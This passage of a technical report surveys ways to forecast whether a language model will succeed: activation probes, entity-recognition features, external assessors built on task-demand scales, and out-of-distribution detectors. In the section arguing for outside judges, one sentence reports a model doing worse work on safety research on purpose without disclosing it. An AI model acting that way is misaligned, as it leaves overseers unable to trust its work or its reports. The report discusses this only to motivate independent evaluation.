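Poor thresholds for delegating caused further losses. Some models, especially OpenAI's, rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the game, found that Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often. A model can therefore have useful information about its chances of success and still choose badly.

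A model's choices about what to delegate add value only if the team does better than either member would alone. If the model gets 50% right and its teammate 60%, delegating everything gives 60%, so the team has to score higher than that. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team did better than both members on any set of questions, with gains of 5.4 points on multiple-choice science and 8.6 points on short factual answers. In most cases the team did substantially worse than its better member.

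### Reading a forecast from the network

If a model's words and choices make poor use of the information it has, a separate program might do better by reading the network directly. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The activation at the last token reflects the whole question, and the network uses it to choose the first token of the reply. A linear probe multiplies each number in this list by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give a score. Researchers train one as follows:

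1. They give the model a question and save the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything.
2. The model answers, and they check whether it is right.
3. After many questions, they calculate weights that give higher scores to activations that came before right answers.
4. They test the probe on new questions, usually after choosing the layer that worked best on separate data.

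Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a particularly simple method. They averaged the activations that preceded right answers, $\mu_{\text{right}}$, and those that preceded wrong answers, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$. The weights are the difference between the averages, $w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$, and the score for a new activation $h$ is

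$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the averages. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1), then $w$ is (3, 4) and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). An activation of (5, 2) has a score of $(2.5 \times 3 + 1 \times 4)/5 = 2.3$. Because this is positive, the activation lies on the side associated with success. The score ranks questions but isn't a probability.

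The researchers trained probes on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested them on other factual questions. They compared the probes with each model's own stated forecast and with programs that saw only the text of the question. The probes' AUROC was higher than the best alternative's by 5 to 18 points on which country a city is in, 10 to 22 points on people's birth years, and 4 to 15 points on Olympic gold medals. One of the text programs did slightly better than the probes on new trivia questions, but it lost accuracy when the subject changed. It had probably learned which kinds of trivia the model was good at, which is of little use for predicting whether the model knows a politician's birth year.

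Probes gave solid results with about 160 examples, and did as well with 2,560 as with the full set of more than 48,000. Models that sometimes said "I don't know" without being told to tended to say it when the probe's score was low.

On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the trivia probes performed close to chance regardless of how many examples they were trained on. They did work on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, so numbers themselves were not the obstacle. GSM8K problems take several steps, and whatever predicts success at recalling a fact may not predict success at a chain of calculations as well. The activations could still contain a signal that predicts success at mathematics, because these probes were trained only on trivia.

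### Features that mark a name as known

For questions about facts, researchers have found part of what such a probe may be detecting. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how Google's Gemma 2 models process the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

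They analysed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into a few parts, called features, from a large dictionary. For each feature, they subtracted how often it was active on unknown names from how often it was active on known ones. They looked for features that separated the two groups well for all four kinds of name. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

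A feature may correlate with an outcome without affecting it, so the researchers changed the activations directly. They asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, and removing the feature made it decline much less often. The "unknown" feature could also make the model decline to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature led it to invent facts about a player who did not exist. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

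*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress that default. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact, these features may suppress the default by mistake, and the model then produces a made-up answer.

A feature for familiar names can therefore indicate that a model doesn't recognize a person, but not that it will confuse the dates of two events in a famous person's life. Ferrando and colleagues found other features that seem to represent uncertainty and help predict wrong answers. For the many tasks that don't depend on a name, a probe has to be trained on the model's successes and failures at similar tasks.

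### Difficulty for models and for people

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on mathematics and programming problems using logistic regression, which directly finds the weights that best predict success instead of comparing two averages. In most comparisons, the probes beat programs that used only a problem's words or only its length. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, the average AUROC across three sets of problems was 0.84 for the probe, 0.64 for the word-based program and 0.61 for the length-based one. The advantage was smaller in programming. For one coding model, the probe scored 0.91 and the word-based program 0.86. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the word-based program scored slightly higher than the probe.

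The researchers used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) to test whether the activations represent a problem's difficulty for people or for the model itself. Each problem has a difficulty score based on school students' results. The researchers trained one set of probes to predict these scores and another to predict how often the model succeeded. They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the problems in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one.

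The correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for the students' difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Part of this gap may arise because the students' scores come from many people, while GPT-OSS-20B made only five attempts per problem. But the Qwen models made 50, and their correlation was still only 0.64.

In practice, difficulty for the model also differed from difficulty for people. The probe for the model's own success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' scores did at every reasoning setting. The longer the model reasoned, the less the probe's predictions agreed with the students' scores. The model wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

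### Longer reasoning and weaker forecasts

GPT-OSS-20B has low, medium and high settings for how long it reasons. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each setting and found that the average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. The model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose across the same settings. This suggests that the model became harder to predict as it became better at mathematics, though the accuracy figures come from one test and the AUROC is an average over three, not including AMC. The results for each test are more mixed than the average.

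| Test | Accuracy, low | Accuracy, high | Probe AUROC, low | Probe AUROC, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 86.6% | 92.0% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 90.0% | 94.4% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 93.3% | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Average of these three | | | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| AMC | 60.3% | 83.7% | 0.79 | 0.69 |

On MATH, the probe worked as well at the high setting as at the low one. Much of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The model got 28 right at the high setting, so the AUROC of 0.38 depends on how the probe ranked two failures. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. AMC gives better evidence of a real decline, because its test set has almost 3,000 problems and the AUROC there fell by ten points.

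One explanation is that longer reasoning makes success depend on steps the model hasn't taken yet. When someone asks for a birth year, the network either can or can't recall it by the time the question ends. Success on a hard problem may depend on which approach the model happens to try, or on whether it notices an error halfway through, and the activation at the end of the question can't record either because neither has happened yet. This would fit the success of trivia probes on facts and their failure on GSM8K. It also fits a comparison of several versions of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which the probe's AUROC on MATH was 0.85 for the version specialized in mathematics and 0.74 for one trained on another model's long reasoning. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites separate work in which long reasoning improved answers but made models worse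 at assessing themselves.

But this explanation doesn't fit well with the steady result on MATH, where the model also hadn't written its reasoning yet when the probe made its prediction. The types of failure may have changed instead. At the low setting, GPT-OSS-20B failed about 40% of the AMC problems, and many of these were probably hard in ways a probe could easily detect. Longer reasoning solved more than half of them. If the remaining failures were mostly slips on problems that looked manageable, AUROC would fall even if the activations contained as much information as before.

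Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information may still be present in a form that a simple weighted sum can't extract. A small neural network used as a probe had an average AUROC of 0.76 at the high setting, against 0.64 for the linear probe. This improvement also depends on the two AIME failures, since the neural network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

If missing steps are the main problem, forecasts should improve as the model completes them. On the software tasks that Barkan and colleagues used, most OpenAI models got better as they worked at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but the Sonnet models lost their early gains. These were stated forecasts, which can be wrong even when the activations contain better information. A fairer test would train probes at several points in the same reasoning and compare each with the best forecast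 that the measured success rates allow. Until that test is done, developers have good reason to use probes for factual questions, and to check them separately for each kind of problem and each reasoning setting before relying on them elsewhere.

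## Predicting a model's success from outside the model

An operator who keeps records of the tasks a model has passed and failed can train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict whether the model will succeed at a new task. Unlike a probe, an assessor doesn't read the model's activations, and it makes its prediction without running the model. The programs that predicted success from a question's words or length, which researchers used as comparisons for probes, were simple assessors.

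### How an assessor works

*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) defines an assessor as an external system that predicts the scores of another system, called the subject. *Beyond the high score* (2025) gives the general form. The inputs are a description $\pi$ of the subject and a task $\mu$, and the output is a probability for each possible score $r$:

$$\hat{p}(r \mid \pi, \mu)$$

If answers are simply right or wrong, the output is a single probability of success. An assessor that serves only one model doesn't need $\pi$. Training it takes four steps:

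1. Run the model on many tasks that were not in its training data, and record which ones it passes.
2. Describe each task with a list of numbers, for example by averaging numerical representations of its words.
3. Train a standard classifier to predict the recorded results from these numbers.
4. Test the forecasts on tasks left out of step 3.

The developer needs correct answers to build the records, but the assessor must forecast without them because, as *100 instances is all you need* (2024) points out, someone who already had the answer would have no reason to ask the model. The same paper describes earlier work in which a small language model predicted the results of much larger ones and could reject almost half of their failures before the larger models ran. The usefulness of this depends on how many successes the small model also rejects.

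### Scales for tasks and models

Assessors typically do badly on tasks unlike those in their records. Learning which words appear in hard calculus problems doesn't help an assessor predict success on contract law tasks. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by describing every task in the same general terms. They wrote 18 scales for rating a task's demands, each running from 0 to "5 or above". The group includes José Hernández-Orallo, who helped introduce assessors in 2022.

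| Group | What the scales rate |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (11 scales) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, recognizing what one does and doesn't know, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5 scales) | Everyday life, formal sciences, natural sciences, applied sciences, social sciences and humanities |
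| Other sources of difficulty (2 scales) | Atypicality (how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books or online) and volume (how long it takes a competent person) |

A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

The knowledge levels correspond roughly to stages of education, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5. As a rule of thumb for all the scales, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question of level $l$, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues have not calibrated the levels on real populations, and one of their examples doesn't fit the rule. In the Sally–Anne test, a child has to realize that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. Zhou and colleagues suggest the test may be level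 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean about one person in 1,000 can pass it, but most children pass by about the age of five. It is safer to read the levels as a rough order of difficulty than as an estimate of how many people can answer.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the levels they settled on averaged 0.86, on an index where values above 0.7 count as good.

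The same scales measure models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Zhou and colleagues estimate it by fitting a falling S-shaped curve to the model's results:

$$P(\text{success at level } d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d-a)}}$$

Here $a$ is the ability and $k$ is how steeply success declines as the level $d$ rises. The fit uses only questions where no other demand is higher, so that a failure on a science question, for example, is less likely to come from difficult logic.

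Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If the test had repeated each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its estimated ability would still have been 4.3, because ability is meant to describe the model regardless of which questions are chosen.

Comparing a model's ability levels with the levels a test demands can explain results that otherwise look inconsistent. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to reason had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It got 90.5% right on GSM8K, where a typical question demands levels of 2, 1 and 0. It got 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. It also did slightly worse on GPQA, a set of science questions, than on the easier version of OlymMATH. GPQA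 requires less reasoning but much more knowledge of natural and applied science.

### Accuracy on new tasks

The forecasts come from a random forest, a classifier that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the logical demand is above 3. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest for each of 15 models, using the 18 demand levels and unguessability as inputs. They compared this approach with a forest given only an average of the question's word representations, and with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned to predict success from the full text.

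The table shows average AUROC across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The full figures are in the preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025).

| Assessor's input | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text, read by fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average of word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
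| None (always forecasts the model's average accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama predicted success as well as the demand levels did. The demand levels were more useful on new benchmarks, where the word-based assessor did no better than chance. The demand-based forecasts were also better calibrated there, with an average error of 0.04 compared with 0.12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

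Microsoft's summary of the method, *ADeLe*, reports a more impressive figure: about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will do on new tasks. This figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which does not mean that 88% of the forecasts were right.

The averages also don't show that results differed between kinds of model. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and predictions for the other reasoning models also became less accurate. Today's leading models also reason at length, so the result for o1 is probably the better guide to them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their collection had too few questions hard enough to show where the strongest models fail.

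Some of the assessor's success comes from recognizing broad types of question. GPT-4o got 99% right on date arithmetic and 27% on a set of chemistry tasks, so a forecast that only distinguished the two would rank many questions correctly. An assessor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability also did fairly well. A company whose requests are all of one type should therefore expect a lower AUROC. The evidence is also limited to questions with short answers that are easy to check. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long or multiple valid answers, and dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because two grading models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly.

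Training the forest for one model took about four seconds on a laptop processor, whereas fine-tuning Llama took around 300 hours on a graphics processor. But the forest needs ratings for each new question. GPT-4o produced these one scale at a time, writing up to 1,000 tokens per scale, which could easily cost more than letting a cheap model attempt the question. Fewer scales may be enough. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues report that an assessor with only six of the 19 inputs lost 0.01 to 0.03 of AUROC on average.

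### Forecasts for a whole task without labelled examples

An assessor learns from graded results, which a user with a new kind of task may not have. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models’ Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, studied this problem for data in tables. Suppose a researcher wants a language model to use each person's age, job and education to estimate the probability that they have health insurance. The researcher has no examples with known outcomes to give the model or to check its estimates against.

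Ren and colleagues tested models on many such tasks and found that performance varied greatly, even between tasks that used the same dataset. Good results at predicting one column of a table are therefore weak evidence that the model can predict another. They then built measures that require no known outcomes and used them to predict a model's overall performance on a task. Some of these measures gave strong signals on new tasks, but a user without any known outcomes can't confirm that a measure works for their own task.

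They also found that a model's probabilities better indicated which individual predictions were right on tasks where the model did well overall. Confidence is therefore least informative on tasks where the model makes the most mistakes, which is where an operator most needs it. It makes sense to decide whether a task suits the model before using confidence to choose among its answers.

### Estimates before and after a test

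Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared people's and chatbots' forecasts of their own performance. They tested four chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini (at first called Bard), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. According to *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's 2025 account of the study for the university, the participants answered trivia questions, predicted the results of American football games and the Academy Awards, and identified hand-drawn sketches. The participants estimated their scores before and after the test.

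People and chatbots had similar success rates, and both tended to overestimate beforehand how well they would do. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates but typically remained a little overconfident. The chatbots did not lower theirs and, if anything, became more overconfident. In the most extreme case, Gemini predicted that it would identify an average of 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did, and Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the other chatbots.

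The researchers collected the data over two years and used updated versions of the chatbots, so the problem was not confined to a single release. All of those versions are now old, and estimates of a total score don't show whether a model can identify which of its answers are wrong. Still, a simple record would have helped a lot in Gemini's case. Anyone who had kept its score from one earlier round of sketches would have forecast about one correct answer in the next round, not ten.

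### The case for an outside judge

Judging how hard a task is can require the same skill as doing it. In the consulting experiment, GPT-4 tended to miss the interview details that changed the answer. A model that misses such details will probably also miss why the problem is hard, so the same oversight will make both its answer and its forecast wrong.

An outside judge can have this problem too, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that rating a task takes less skill than solving it. GPT-4o answered 71% of their questions correctly and o1 answered 84%, yet GPT-4o's ratings could be used to predict o1's results with an AUROC of 0.85 on familiar tasks. When the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did the rating, agreement with the human raters fell to 0.74 and the forecasts became moderately worse. A rater clearly needs some skill, and even the human raters had trouble with questions outside their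 expertise. Any rater could still miss a well-hidden trap and give the question low levels.

A model's report about itself may also be insincere, which is another reason to prefer an outside judge. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. An assessor relies on the results of a model's work rather than the model's own reports about it. If a model holds back only on certain kinds of work, the assessor will miss this unless its records include that work and someone has graded it properly.

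An outside predictor has an advantage only with good records of the model's past results. Zhou and colleagues cite a forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance. An assessor can learn from thousands of results, while a person usually remembers a few. A chatbot normally starts each conversation with no record of its past results, unless someone puts one in the prompt.

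Even general scales predict less accurately on tasks unlike those in the records, as the drop in AUROC on new benchmarks shows. Ratings can also miss details that affect a particular model's success. Two phrasings of a question would normally get the same demand levels, even if the model answers only one correctly, as happened with "3913 + 92 =" and "Add 3913 and 92".

An assessor also goes out of date when the model changes. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 41% of the questions right, so a well-calibrated assessor for it would predict an average success rate of about 41%. Its forecasts for GPT-4o would be about 30 percentage points too low on average. The question ratings remain valid, but the operator has to run the new model on the questions and train a new forest. A reduced set of 6,179 questions gives similar ability profiles with less work, and *100 instances is all you need* explores testing a new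 model on only a few questions and drawing on the records of other models. The scales may also need harder levels. The ADeLe Team, which maintains them, says that much more powerful models have appeared since the first version in March 2025 and has called for help in developing new scales.

Few studies directly compare a model's own forecasts with outside ones. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* cites a study in which assessors predicted success better than models' own confidence did on more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Zhou and colleagues relied on earlier work of this kind and did not compare their assessor with the 15 models' own forecasts. However, probes, which read a model's activations, usually beat programs that saw only the question, so the activations contain useful information that the text doesn't reveal. The best forecaster may be an outside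 program that learns from past results and also reads the activations. But the companies behind most leading models don't give customers access to activations, so many operators will have only the question and past results to work with.

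## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Thresholds, probes and assessors become less reliable on requests unlike the examples their developers used. A system might therefore first check whether a request is unusual and, if so, pass it to a person. Researchers call this check out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An OOD input is one unlike those in a stated reference set, such as a model's training data, and a detector scores how unusual each input is.

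*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, which changes an input's appearance but not its correct label, from semantic shift, which introduces something the model has no label for. For a classifier that tells cats from dogs, a cartoon cat is a covariate shift and a photograph of an airplane is a semantic shift. An operator would usually want the classifier to label the cartoon as a cat and flag the airplane, but a detector that responds to anything unusual may flag both.

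### Four standard scores

The simplest score for a classifier is its maximum class probability, the largest of the probabilities that softmax produces. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Another score, called energy, uses the raw scores $z_i$ that go into softmax:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

A high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Suppose the cat–dog classifier gives one photograph raw scores of 10 and 8, and another 2 and 0. Softmax depends only on the gap between scores, so the maximum class probability is 88% for both. The energies are −10.1 and −2.1, so by this measure the second photograph is much less familiar.

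The probability that a language model gives to the whole input text, called its likelihood, can also serve as a score. A low likelihood suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

Mahalanobis distance works with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents its inputs. Let $\mu$ be the average embedding in the reference set and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance $d$ from the average to a new embedding $h$ is given by

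$$d^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. For an embedding $(a, b)$ the formula becomes

$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 - 1.6ab + b^2}{0.36}$$

The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the embedding (2, 2) and 3.2 for (1, −1), although (2, 2) is twice as far from the average in a straight line. Both numbers in (2, 2) are high, which fits the usual pattern, while (1, −1) combines a high number with a low one, which is rare in the reference set. In *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), Mahalanobis distance separated toxic texts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for straight-line distance.

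AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Papers also report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower values are better.

### Why strange inputs can look probable

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that likelihood, seemingly the most direct of these scores, can fail badly. Image models trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The models seemed to have captured low-level statistics of the images but little of their content.

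Likelihood can mislead a detector partly because the most probable single outcome may almost never occur. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 throws is 100 heads. It is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails, but it occurs only once in about 38,000 attempts. Most attempts produce around ten tails because there are so many ways to arrange them. A detector based on likelihood would still rate 100 heads as the most normal result. Similarly, a page that repeats one sentence 200 times is very predictable, so a language model may assign it a higher probability than an ordinary news article.

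Embeddings have a similar geometry. Ganguly and colleagues embedded 10,000 ordinary prompts as lists of 1,024 numbers and measured how far each embedding lay from the average. The distances closely followed the pattern for independent, normally distributed numbers. If each number has a standard deviation of 1, 90% of points in that pattern lie between about 30.8 and 33.2 from the centre, and practically none lie near the centre, where the density is highest. Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness as likelihood, because ranking inputs by it is equivalent to ranking them by likelihood under a normal distribution. Some newer methods test whether an input is typical instead of whether it is probable. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), for example, converts each input into noise and checks whether the result looks like an ordinary random sample.

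A better model of the familiar data does not necessarily help. To rank inputs by how likely they are to be unfamiliar, a detector needs the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

and likelihood supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones come from an identical curve centred on 2. A model that has learned the familiar curve perfectly flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC works out at 0.86. A model that wrongly places the centre far below 0 simply flags high numbers, and it scores 0.92, the best possible result.

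### Summaries and translations

A model that writes text has no short list of classes, so researchers had to adapt the scores. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), Ren, Luo and colleagues studied a model trained to summarize BBC news articles. When given CNN articles, it sometimes returned only "All images are copyrighted".

They averaged the network's activations over a text to get one embedding, then measured its Mahalanobis distance from the training texts. A relative version subtracts the distance to a broad collection of web pages, so it measures whether a text is closer to the BBC training articles than to text in general. They compared both distances with the perplexity of the model's summary, $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. Perplexity is low when the model assigns high probability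 to its own summary. The table shows the AUROC for separating BBC articles from four other sources.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Distance of the article | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative distance of the article | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
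| Relative distance of the summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than chance at detecting the CNN and Daily Mail articles as unfamiliar, because the model's summaries of them had lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. The embeddings worked much better. For an English–French translation model, the relative distance of the input also gave high AUROCs for religious text (0.957), software text (0.959) and film subtitles (0.969), but only 0.389 for legal text. Nearly half the distinct words in the legal sentences also occurred in the training data.

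Averaging a text's token vectors can hide what makes the text unusual. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *AP-OOD* with two-token texts. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The average is about (0, 0) in every case, so no measure of distance between averages can separate the two groups.

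AP-OOD replaces the plain average with one that gives more weight to some tokens than others. If $Z$ contains the token embeddings as columns, the method learns a direction $w$ and calculates

$$\bar{z} = Z\,\text{softmax}(\beta Z^\top w)$$

where $\beta$ controls how uneven the weights are. With $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the familiar tokens match the direction to the extent of 2 and −2, so softmax gives the first 98% of the weight and the result is about (0.96, 0.96). The unfamiliar tokens both have a match of 0, so they get equal weights and the result stays at (0, 0). The full method learns many such directions and adds up the squared differences from the reference set.

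On summarization, AP-OOD cut the average FPR95 from 27.84% for the best earlier method in the comparison to 4.67%, without training on any unfamiliar examples. On translation, it cut the rate only from 77.08% to 70.37%, so a translation service that used it and accepted 95% of familiar sentences would still accept most unfamiliar ones.

### What counts as familiar to a general model?

A general chat model has no reference set as clear as a collection of BBC articles, because its developer trained it on a large part of the available text and usually keeps the details private. Hofmann and colleagues add that training has several phases, so it is unclear which one should define what is normal. For example, a medical question might be common in the raw text but rare among the examples used to train the model to follow instructions.

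Researchers who need inputs that are definitely unfamiliar to a model sometimes have to build the model themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model that processes text letter by letter and was trained from scratch on simple stories that should contain no spelling mistakes. A misspelt word is therefore new to it. The same test would be of little use on a commercial chat model, whose training data contains many misspelt words.

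Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, get around the missing reference set. They treat each choice of token as a classification over the vocabulary, and an error in reasoning as an OOD event. One of their scores measures how far the final activation $z$ would have to move before the model preferred a different token $c$ to its top choice $\hat{c}$:

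$$D(z, c) = \frac{\left|(w_{\hat{c}} - w_c)^\top z + (b_{\hat{c}} - b_c)\right|}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c \rVert}$$

The weights $w$ and offsets $b$ belong to the network's last layer, and the numerator is the gap between the two tokens' raw scores. If the gap is 3 and the weight vectors are 2 apart, the distance is 1.5. The method divides this distance by the activation's distance from the average training activation, then averages over likely alternatives and over all the tokens in the answer. Only the developer can calculate the training average, so Liu and colleagues instead use the point where the last layer gives every token the same score, which they can derive from the layer's weights.

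The table shows how well the score separated right from wrong answers, by AUROC.

| Model | Score | Common sense (CSQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Algebra (AQuA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Boundary distance | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
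| Qwen 2.5 7B | Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Boundary distance | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Boundary distance did best throughout and added only about 2% to the running time. Semantic entropy was at a disadvantage because it used just three samples here, compared with ten in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues note that their method's advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

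This score measures how close the model came to writing something else, so it is another form of after-the-fact confidence. Despite its origin, it doesn't measure unfamiliarity in the usual sense, because it never compares the question with a reference set. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) stays closer to the original idea. It treats correct reasoning as a smooth path through the network's activations and looks for the first step that leaves the path. One version of the detector worked across models and datasets, but it needs information about which steps are right. A second version, which doesn't need that information, did well on familiar data but collapsed on new data.

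### Unfamiliar tasks that models solve

A system that used a perfect out-of-distribution detector to decide which tasks to attempt would still make many mistakes, because models fail some familiar tasks and solve some unfamiliar ones.

| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | "3913 + 92 =" | "Add 3913 and 92" |
| Unfamiliar | A 2026 proof of a long-open conjecture | A CNN article, for the model trained on BBC news |

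Zhou and colleagues gave the two sums as an example of how a model can fail when only the wording changes. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for years. Earlier papers usually discuss such a conjecture, so its wording is familiar, but no existing text contains a proof. A detector that takes only the question as input can't measure how much new work the answer will take.

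A system that attempted only familiar tasks would still fail at some of them, and it would decline some unfamiliar tasks it could do. Suppose it receives 900 familiar requests, with a 90% success rate, and 100 unfamiliar ones, with a 60% success rate. If a detector identified every unfamiliar request and the system declined them all, it would avoid 40 failures but lose 60 successes, and 90 failures would remain. The error rate on attempted requests would fall only from 13% to 10%. The detector would have an AUROC of 1 for unfamiliarity but only 0.62 for predicting success.

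In Ren and colleagues' results too, the relative distance of a summary could identify sources that the model handled badly but gave little help in finding bad summaries of familiar articles. People rated summaries of articles from four sources on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated how closely each score's ranking of the summaries matched the ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Across all four sources, relative distance reached 0.385 and perplexity 0.300. Among the familiar BBC articles alone, distance reached only 0.053 and perplexity 0.256. Combining the two scores gave 0.415 across all sources, so each added something. In translation, the legal text that no detector flagged was also among the text the model translated best, so flagging it would have been a mistake.

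Unfamiliarity is some evidence that a model will fail. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a language model's performance can drop abruptly when the input is in a very different language or uses highly specialized jargon. A detector helps more if the model does much worse on unfamiliar requests, and an operator can find out how much worse only by checking some of the answers to them.

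### When detection is learnable

A detector normally learns from familiar examples alone, since nobody can collect examples of everything else. Fang, Li and colleagues examine when this can work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if, as the number of familiar examples grows, a method's results approach the best that any available detector could achieve. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

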